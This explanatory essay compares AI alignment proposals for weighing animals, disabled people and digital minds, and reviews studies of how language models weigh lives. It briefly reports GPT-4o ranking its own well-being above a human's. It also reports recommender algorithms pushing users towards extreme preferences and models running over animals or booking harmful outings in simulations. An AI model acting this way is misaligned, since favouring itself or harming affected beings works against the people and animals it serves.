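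Measurement is difficult even with adults who can speak. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records how she drives will speed, while one that asks how she thinks she should drive will save energy. He cites a review of 41 studies in which the rate at which people discounted future gains and losses ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the researchers used different methods. Cows and frogs cannot answer questions, so researchers have to observe their behaviour or scan their brains, and make large assumptions to interpret the results.

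*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that efforts to align AI rely heavily on human preferences, such as those inferred from users' clicks, and warns that these may be misinformed or adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted them to what is available. For example, someone who has always lived in an institution may not ask to leave. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that without careful calibration, AI models will by default serve the "most legible or economically powerful preferences". An AI system can therefore give almost no weight to a being with full moral standing because it cannot detect that being's preferences.

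Aggregation can go wrong even when everyone has standing and the measurements are accurate. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever sent it messages, so a few persistent users taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this, but equal votes make little sense if bacteria also have standing.

### Counting animals only as far as people care about them

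In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which are uncertain what those preferences are. He explains in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* that such a machine would learn from people's behaviour, and its uncertainty would give it a reason to ask permission and let people switch it off.

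Under this proposal, animals count only indirectly. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret reports two arguments Russell discusses for this approach. The first is that human preferences already include some concern for animals' well-being, and the second is that it is hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than people do.

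An animal's indirect weight depends on how many people care about it and how much. Suppose each of 1,000 people would give up 0.0001 units of their own welfare to spare a hen one unit of suffering. Her weight is then 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. If 990 of them do not care but the other 10 would each give up 0.05 units, her weight rises to 0.5. Strong concern from a few people can therefore protect her better than mild concern from everyone.

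But this weight depends on human feelings, not on what the animal feels. If each of eight billion people would give up a billionth of a unit for a panda, the panda's weight is 8, and its pain counts for eight times as much as the same pain in a person whom nobody else cares about. A shrimp that suffers as much might have a weight of zero. If equal welfare should count equally, indirect inclusion can give an animal too much weight as well as too little.

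In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. He wants to correct for preferences based on ignorance or poor reasoning. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would want box B if he knew where the diamond was. Stronger wishes count for more, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

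Under the proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, only the wishes of living humans would count at the start, although these humans could later extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky expects this to protect animals. He thinks few people would gain much from hurting them once superintelligence existed, so even a small group that strongly objected should prevail. This is plausible for factory farming, since a superintelligence could presumably make meat without animals. It is less clear for wild animals, because reducing their suffering might require many people to give up something they value, such as untouched nature.

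He also considers a future in which 90% of people, even after reflection, want to be allowed to own artificial people and hurt them. As a safeguard, he suggests giving the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the outcome, based on what they would want after the same kind of reflection. If they reject it, the system tries again without the wishes of anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if they had the power. If the contributors reject the new result, the system shuts down. The safeguard protects artificial people only if the contributors care about them.

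Yudkowsky gives several reasons for not including other mammals directly. Thinking that they matter may be a mistake, and if they do matter, humans should discover this on reflection. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange, such as wanting to rule over other suffering animals. Finally, people disagree about animals, and he thinks programmers should be fair to those who do not care about them. He acknowledges that the possibility of error and the danger of strange wishes would equally justify the project's contributors in excluding the rest of humanity. His case for including all people but not other mammals therefore depends mostly on fairness between people who might otherwise fight over the project, since animals can neither support nor oppose it.

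Young children and isolated tribes cannot support or oppose it either, but Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people would be "jerkish" and that they will live in the resulting future. He adds that their relatives might take offence and that including them keeps the boundary simple. But many animals will live in that future too, and ignoring them could also be unkind. The other two reasons are political. They may help people agree on a project, but they do not show that an animal's suffering matters less.

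### Including every sentient being directly

Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, including any that come to exist later. The system would model each mind and work out what that mind would want if it knew more and had longer to think. It would improve only the models, not the beings themselves. A being would count if there were a non-negligible chance that it was sentient.

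Moret compares excluding animals to building a system that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Men might decide on reflection that women's interests count equally, but hardly anyone would accept the risk that they wouldn't decide this. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, because people tend to care less about beings unlike them and have already built factory farms. He also fears suffering on a scale far greater than anything in Earth's history, for example if people spread wildlife to other planets or ran vast numbers of detailed simulations of animals. This argument assumes that animals matter morally, so it will not persuade anyone who denies this.

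Yudkowsky's worry about strange wishes applies to predators, which might want a violent world. Moret answers that the victims' wishes would count too, and that the desire to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This reply holds if the system adds up the strength of wishes, but not if each being has one vote and the predators outnumber their victims. It also does not rule out strange wishes that cause no great suffering but leave humans with little influence.

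Another objection is that most people would vote against giving animals an equal say, so imposing it would be undemocratic. Moret replies that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to representation, including animals. He adds that people in the past would have excluded many powerless humans, and that it would have been better if they had considered the moral reasons for including them. He answers the objection that including only humans is simpler by saying that including only one person would be simpler still.

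The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy fears that extrapolation would amount to replacing people with improved versions of themselves. Moret points out that changing a model of someone does not change the person. He thinks the preferences in better-informed models are very unlikely to include killing everyone and starting again, and that if they included enhancing anyone, this could be done gradually enough to preserve that individual's identity.

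Other critics point to the number of insects. There are an estimated 20 quadrillion ants, about 2.5 million for each person. Moret suggests multiplying the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. Even if that probability were 1% for ants, and each ant's interests were a ten-thousandth as strong as a person's, ants would count for 2.5 million × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 2.5 times as much as all humans. Moret also argues that ants might want something different after extrapolation, but nobody knows what that would be.

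He has doubts about putting the proposal into practice. A system that valued digital minds might create many of them but fail to recognise when they suffered. A mistake that reversed a system's goal would be especially terrible if the goal covered every sentient being. Pressing for the proposal could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He concludes that there are strong reasons to include animals directly, but that these risks make it unclear whether anyone should try.

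### A person who cannot say what she wants

Suppose a woman with a radical cognitive disability enjoys music and dislikes loud voices but cannot speak or point. Russell's proposal gives her standing because she is human, and the machine would learn what she wants from her behaviour. Russell argues that people usually do what they want when a choice is obvious, so if she turns towards music, the machine can infer that she likes it.

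The machine would also have to allow for what she cannot do. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell uses the example of Lee Sedol, a champion Go player who lost to the AlphaGo program. An observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose, because he made losing moves. Similarly, a machine might wrongly infer that the woman was not thirsty because she did not reach for a glass.

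She also has standing under coherent extrapolated volition, but her extrapolated wishes might mainly prevent things rather than make them happen. Yudkowsky gives less influence to wishes that would be hard to explain to the actual person, and reduces their power to make things happen more than their power to prevent them. Almost any extrapolated wish would be hard to explain to this woman. He also worries that infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would consider rescue, even after extrapolation. Partly for this reason, he prefers to start with the combined wishes of humanity, so other people could decide what helps her.

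Moret's proposal gives standing to a severely disabled woman, as it does to a hen, because she can feel. Her extrapolated wishes would presumably include avoiding pain, but if they are worked out by imagining her able to reason like a philosopher, they might also include things that would do her no good.

| Proposal | Hen | Woman who cannot state preferences | Future digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
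| Russell | As far as people care | Directly, through her behaviour | As far as people care |
| Yudkowsky | As far as people would care on reflection | Directly, as a living human | As far as people would care on reflection |
| Moret | Directly | Directly | Directly, once it exists |

Designers could avoid extrapolation by measuring her interests instead of her wishes. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers aligning AI with people's interests, which on one theory include exercising certain core capabilities. Such a system could count her comfort and the company she enjoys even though she never asks for them. But the designers would have to choose a theory of welfare. A theory that valued independence highly could undervalue her life, as the questionnaires behind QALYs might.

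### Welfare per unit of resources

On the total view, an optimiser that can create beings should also consider how much welfare it could produce by creating new ones. It would compare them by a simple ratio:

**weighted welfare per unit of resources = status weight × probability of sentience × welfare ÷ upkeep**

Suppose a system controls 100 million units of resources a year. The figures below are invented. The fourth column is status weight multiplied by probability of sentience.

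| Being | Upkeep per year | Welfare per year | Combined weight | Weighted welfare per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Adult who needs costly care | 3,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.017 |
| Hen | 20 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Digital mind | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

If the system spent its whole budget on typical adults, it could support 100,000 people and produce 5 million units of weighted welfare. It could instead support 100 billion digital minds and produce 100 million units, so it would choose the digital minds, although each has a thousandth of a person's weight. It would prefer people only if a digital mind's weight fell below 0.00005. If a digital mind's upkeep were ten times lower, this threshold would also be ten times lower, so the system would choose digital minds at any positive weight if their upkeep were low enough.

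The combined weight of 0.001 could mean that each mind is certainly sentient but has a very low status weight, or that each has full status weight but only a 0.1% chance of being sentient. In the second case, if the minds are all alike, the system would almost certainly have filled the world with things that feel nothing.

The hundred-billionth digital mind adds as much to the total as the first, so everyone else gets nothing, whereas the disabled person in Sen's example always kept some income. People who need costly care would be at risk even without digital minds. The resources that support one of them could support three typical adults, producing 150 units of welfare instead of 50. The prior-existence view avoids these results, but it ignores any misery the new beings would suffer.

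In 2021 work that Moret cites, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe two ways in which digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than humans. People could use very few resources to create and run huge numbers of copies, or a single digital mind could gain far more than a human from the same resources, like Nozick's utility monster. In the table, multiplying a digital mind's welfare by 1,000 has the same effect on the ratio as dividing its upkeep by 1,000.

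A system that maximises satisfied wishes could also create minds that are very easy to satisfy. To prevent this, Moret proposes that the system should always follow the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist at the time, so new beings would have a say only once they existed. He expects the existing beings to foresee the danger and refuse to create such minds. The safeguard depends on that refusal, so if enough digital minds with a say wanted more of their own kind, the rule would not stop them from taking over. Baum sees a dilemma here, because AIs that could copy themselves might outvote everyone else, but denying them a vote for that reason would resemble apartheid.

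An optimiser can also change the preferences of those who already exist. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell says that social media algorithms that maximise clicks have learned to push people towards more extreme preferences, because people with such preferences click more predictably.

### Alternatives to one fixed sum

Designers could build in uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik report in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment tends to manage such uncertainty through social aggregation, which combines different people's views. Designers could instead weigh the theories. The simplest method multiplies the value of an outcome under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the total view is right and a 90% chance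 that only people count. Filling the world with digital minds then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 million = 10 million units, while filling it with people is worth 5 million under either theory. Digital minds still have the higher expected value, and would whenever the total view had more than a 5% chance of being right.

A bargaining model, which Bostrom calls a moral parliament, could give people more protection. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and they can use their influence on the decisions that matter most under their theory. Suppose 1,000 people already exist and need 1 million units of resources, or 1% of the total. If the system leaves them this share and spends the rest on digital minds, weighted welfare falls from 100 million to 99.05 million, a loss of less than 1%. A defender of the total view could accept this loss in return for support on other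 decisions, although a pure maximiser would not.

However, the outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if negotiations fail. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a danger in one proposal for combining people's wishes, which gives everyone a small chance of becoming dictator if there is no agreement. If 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, the others might have to give them nearly all the resources to prevent it. A guaranteed minimum for everyone could remove this threat, but someone would have to decide who "everyone" includes.

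Constraints against harm can also offer protection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a rule, based on Mill's harm principle, that would let people use AI however they wished as long as they did not harm others. Such a rule could forbid a system to take what existing people need, without requiring it to create anyone. It protects hens only if "others" includes them. *AI Alignment*, which Singer wrote with several colleagues, proposes giving AI systems at least a basic concern for animals and preventing harm to them where this has no significant cost. In the poultry shed, this might require the system to run the fans if they cost €1, but it is less clear whether it would if they cost €100. Most people would find this proposal easier to accept than equal consideration of interests, but it gives animals the least protection where exploiting them is most profitable.

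Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, instead of a single true moral theory. A public procedure could give people a say in choosing these principles, but hens and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities could not take part without representatives. Someone would have to appoint those representatives and decide how many votes they had, which would again raise the questions of whose interests count and how to combine them.

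The views that a procedure combines can also change for bad reasons. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's values to influence the AI systems that follow them. For example, meat producers could use advertising to make people care less about hens, which would lower the hens' indirect weight without changing how much they suffer. *Position* (2026) rejects aggregated human preferences as a target because even coherent preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction and collapse. But designers who give up on public preferences must choose other values themselves and justify that choice to people who disagree.

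### Animals in published AI principles

Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, searched published work on AI ethics for discussion of animals. They found it in only one of 72 statements of AI ethics principles, the Serbian government's, and in just seven of more than 200 papers and books on AI, AI ethics and alignment. The welfare of conscious machines, which were still hypothetical, came up far more often.

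These counts show how little attention the field paid to animals up to 2023, but not how AI systems treated animals. The objective given to the system in the poultry shed is separate from any set of principles. A language model also learns from human writing, much of which expresses concern for animals, so it may give their interests some weight even if its developer's principles never mention them.

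## How current AI models weigh animals and less capable humans

Developers do not give language models an explicit weight for a pig or a person, but researchers can look for implicit weights in the models' choices. They have asked models whom to rescue, had them compare numbers of lives, and put them in charge of simulated tractors and travel bookings. The choices vary so much with the task and its wording that no single set of weights fits them all.

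### A chimpanzee, a person and one dose of medicine

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on dilemmas in which two individuals are dying of a disease and there is medicine for only one. Each individual was a human or a chimpanzee, described as having either high or low cognitive capacity, and all had the same capacity to suffer. A human and a chimpanzee at the same level were described as having identical cognitive capacities. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 296 Americans in an earlier survey.

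Answers ran from 1 (definitely save the human) to 7 (definitely save the chimpanzee), with 4 meaning it would be equally right to save either.

| Human | Chimpanzee | People's average | Averages of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | High capacity | 2.65 | Five between 5.86 and 7, two at 4 |
| High capacity | High capacity | 1.72 | All at 4 |
| Low capacity | Low capacity | 2.08 | All at 4 |
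| High capacity | Low capacity | 2.05 | Six between 1 and 1.72, one at 4 |

People favoured the human over the chimpanzee in every case, but the models did so only when the human was more capable. When the chimpanzee was more capable, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it over the human, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rated the two equally.

These answers resemble a hierarchical view that ranks beings by their actual capacities and gives no extra status to humans who could have been persons. They might also reflect a belief that more capable beings have more future welfare to lose. But welfare alone does not easily explain why every model was indifferent when capacities were equal, since humans usually live longer than chimpanzees and a utilitarian would therefore have some reason to save the human.

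The wording of the dilemmas may have produced much of the pattern. The patients differed only in species and cognitive capacity, so capacity was an obvious basis for choosing. Jotautaitė and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models would also have favoured a plainly irrelevant trait if the dilemmas had drawn attention to it. They also assume that the surveys were in the models' training data, so the models may have learned which answers look ethical.

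The same models gave very different answers to dilemmas in which a rescuer can save the passengers of only one of two sinking boats, with varying numbers of humans and animals aboard. Four of the seven models always saved the humans over dogs, and six always saved them over pigs, even when the choice was between one person and 100 animals. On a scale where 0 means no preference and about 15 means always saving the humans, the models scored between 13.4 and 15. Adults in the earlier survey scored 9.9 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs, and children scored 0.2 and 4.6.

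Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to cognitive capacity in both tasks, and assume that humans have more of it unless told otherwise. A utilitarian could save one person over 100 pigs only by assuming that pigs have a very small capacity for welfare. Suppose the person has 40 years left to live and each pig has 10, and that all of them are equally well off relative to their own welfare range. Leaving aside effects on others, saving the person then produces more welfare only if a pig's range is less than 4% of a human's. The Moral Weight Project's median estimate is 51.5%, which favors saving the pigs, while neuron counts give 0.5%, which favors saving the person.

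### Choosing between two people

Another of the disease dilemmas offered the medicine to one of two humans, one with high and one with low cognitive capacity. Six of the seven models favoured the more capable person, and Llama 4 Maverick again rated the two equally. If 1 means definitely saving the more capable person, the six models averaged between 1 and 2.4, while people averaged 3.2, a weak preference. (The paper's table lists the two patients in the opposite order, which would reverse the result, but its text says that both people and models favoured the more capable patient.)

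This dilemma is highly relevant to how models value disabled people's lives, but it is a crude test because "low cognitive capacity" doesn't specify whether the person enjoys life, has friends or is in pain, all of which matter to a utilitarian. The models may have relied on a stereotype for these missing details, or used the only difference they were given. In either case, a hospital that rationed treatment this way would disadvantage patients whom the US rule on value assessment methods is meant to protect.

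Studies of medical rationing suggest that models do not always favour whoever would benefit most. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics. All of them chose justice most often, in 57% to 70% of the comparisons that included it. They usually treated justice as an equal distribution of resources, and less often as helping those in greatest need. A health service that maximised QALYs would often do the opposite. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models judged patients' moral responsibility much as people do, but refused to use those judgements to allocate scarce treatment.

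*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested were less even-handed. They prioritized kidney patients in sharply different ways from people, and they rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin toss. Further training on a few examples often brought their decisions closer to human ones.

These studies bear on disability only indirectly, but they give a reason not to generalise from the dilemma about two people. A model may endorse equality when choosing between named principles, but still decide by a trait when choosing between two patients who differ only in that trait. The studies also tested different models, so the wording of the questions may not explain all of the difference in results.

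### Exchange rates between lives

Some researchers have tried to calculate how many lives of one kind a model treats as equal to one life of another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility score to each outcome that best predicted the choices. For each kind of life, they then fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers of lives:

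**utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b**

If the curves for American and Japanese lives both have *a* = 1, but *b* is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, although the model might deny any such preference when asked directly. GPT-4o's choices also ranked its own well-being, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American.

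A rate of 10 to 1 does not mean that GPT-4o gives an American's welfare a tenth of the weight. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to two adds as much utility as going from 500 to 1,000, but a utilitarian would count the second increase as 500 times larger if the lives were equally good. The calculation also turns modest differences in utility into large ratios. If *a* were 2 for both countries, the same utility gap of 2.3 would give a rate of only about 3 to 1.

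The exchange rates also depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, make the same kinds of choices either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, so a rate of 10 to 1 in one context might be nearly 25 to 1 in another. The rank of outcomes about saving animals changed especially often, differing significantly in 34% of comparisons between contexts, against 24% for human lives and 7% for world events such as nuclear war.

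Even a consistent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, rank outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or animals of various species. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time.

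This result makes it less likely that the models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. But a model could still act on its ranking when it has to choose directly between an animal and something else.

### What a tractor driver will pay to spare a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will use extra fuel to avoid driving over animals in a simulated farm game. The tests ran mainly in July 2026. The model drives two tractors that collect corn, each starting with about 200 units of fuel. Whenever an animal blocks the way, the autopilot stops and offers three options. Driving over the animal uses no extra fuel, swerving usually uses 2 units, and leaving the pasture uses more. Hitting a rock loses 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the models could evidently use the fuel figures they were given.

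The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions, and neither had a rule about animals. One told the model that its team would be scored on harvest and teamwork. The other added morality as a third criterion and asked the model to act as it judged a moral agent should. The table shows how often each of the nine models drove over an animal that blocked its way.

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
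|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

For six models that reason before they answer, results can be compared between instructions that mentioned morality and instructions that did not. When the instructions mentioned morality, five of the six killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. When they did not, all six killed more than 84%. Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, which do not reason first, killed most animals either way. With morality mentioned, turning off reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of animals it killed from 4.5% to 94.3%.

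High rates of driving over animals are stronger evidence of how a model weighs them than low rates are. The tractors had enough fuel to collect the whole harvest without killing anything, and they never ran out. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in 30 games and still delivered more of its own farm's corn than any other model. Because swerving sacrificed almost nothing, a model that swerved may have given the animal only a small weight, while a model that drove over it gave it hardly any. In about a fifth of cases, swerving used no extra fuel, but some models still drove over the animal.

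The researchers also varied how much fuel swerving used. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% at the highest amount tested, so the test gives only a lower bound on how much fuel it would use to spare an animal.

The instructions also contained four points about how to drive, left over from an earlier version of the game, that affected the results despite having nothing to do with animals' interests. They included a reminder that most obstacles could be flattened without penalty. When these points were removed, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. Filler text of the same length did not bring Gemini's rate back up, so the points' content mattered, not just their length. An operator could therefore change how a system treats animals by editing a few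 lines about driving.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and all of them killed boars more often than pigs. Boars and pigs are close relatives, so a difference in their capacity for welfare is unlikely to explain this. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because they are valuable property, but the models' messages during the game do not confirm this.

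### Booking a bullfight

In the farm game, models are told which animal is involved and the price of sparing it. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models would consider animals without such a prompt. A customer asks an AI travel agent for an exciting experience in a city, without mentioning animal welfare. The agent searches six to eight options and buys a ticket. In Seville, for example, it can book a bullfight, a visit to a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five activities that harm no animals, such as a flamenco show.

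The test has 13 scenarios, including elephant rides, dolphin shows and horse races. The researchers varied prices, ratings and the order of the options to get 156 results for each of ten models. An agent that chose at random would avoid exploiting animals 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did worst, with 19%.

Most of the models were thus much more likely than chance to book an experience that exploits animals. But chance is a misleading standard, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request best. An agent that chose only by fit with the request would also score well below 65%. The researchers have not yet tested human travel agents, who might also book the harmful option.

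Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions said the agent worked for an ethical travel company that considers people, animals and places. Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1 reached only 54%. These gains might reflect a concern for animals that the models do not usually apply, or the models might just have been following the company's stated values.

The models also treated similar animals very differently. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Scores tended to be higher for activities whose coverage in searches, news and Wikipedia focused more on animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). With so few scenarios, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models learn concern for animals from public controversy. If so, a dolphin would count for more where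 more people had complained about its treatment, as it would under Stuart Russell's proposal to count animals only through human preferences.

### Why the tests rank models differently

A survey measures what a model says about animals, the farm game measures what it will give up to spare one, and the travel test measures whether it takes them into account at all. A model can do well on one and badly on another. *HarvestBench* reports that, of the four models on both leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the travel test and worst on the farm. The main results in the two papers have only that model in common, so readers cannot check the full comparison there. Claude Opus 4.8 did well in the travel test and also on the farm, where it drove over 0.6% of animals in a side experiment.

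Models' answers about animals are also inconsistent. On a seven-point scale of agreement with speciesist statements, the seven models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while people averaged 3.6. Yet most of these models always chose to save one person over 100 dogs. In a larger test, 17 models classified 86% of a set of statements about eating, hunting or otherwise using animals as speciesist, but judged only 34% of them morally wrong.

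Models may also favour different animals in different tasks. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, the models refused or objected 95% of the time if the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but usually complied if it was a pig, cow or chicken. In the farm scenario, models spared pigs, cows and chickens more often than animals such as opossums and boars. The results do not strictly conflict, because the two tests compared farm animals with different species. But a pig may get less protection as food than as a farmer's property, although it can suffer just as much in both cases.

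The farm game requires the model to give something up, so it is more informative than a survey for someone deciding whether to let a model run a poultry shed. But its results apply only to the instructions the researchers used. The safest test would use the shed's own instructions, prices and equipment.

### Training in concern for animals

Developers could try to train a model to care about animals, so that its concern would depend less on instructions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on about 2,500 artificial documents that resembled research reports and policy papers. The documents presented concern for animals as normal for a helpful AI assistant and as good practice for institutions. The researchers trained another copy on questions and answers with a similar message.

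Both copies then answered 26 questions about situations involving animals, and another AI model graded the answers. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for the copy trained on questions and answers. The document-trained copy was also trained on about 27 times as much relevant text, so the difference may reflect the amount of training and not just its form.

In a separate comparison, models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. This is some evidence that concern for animals need not reduce concern for people. It does not show whether the models would treat people with cognitive disabilities any better.

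The advantage from the documents did not last. After further training on 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the two copies scored 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that was no longer significant. Commercial developers usually train their models on far more examples, so they might have to repeat the training on the documents or do it at a later stage. The test measured only written answers, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would avoid hitting a pig if it were driving a car.
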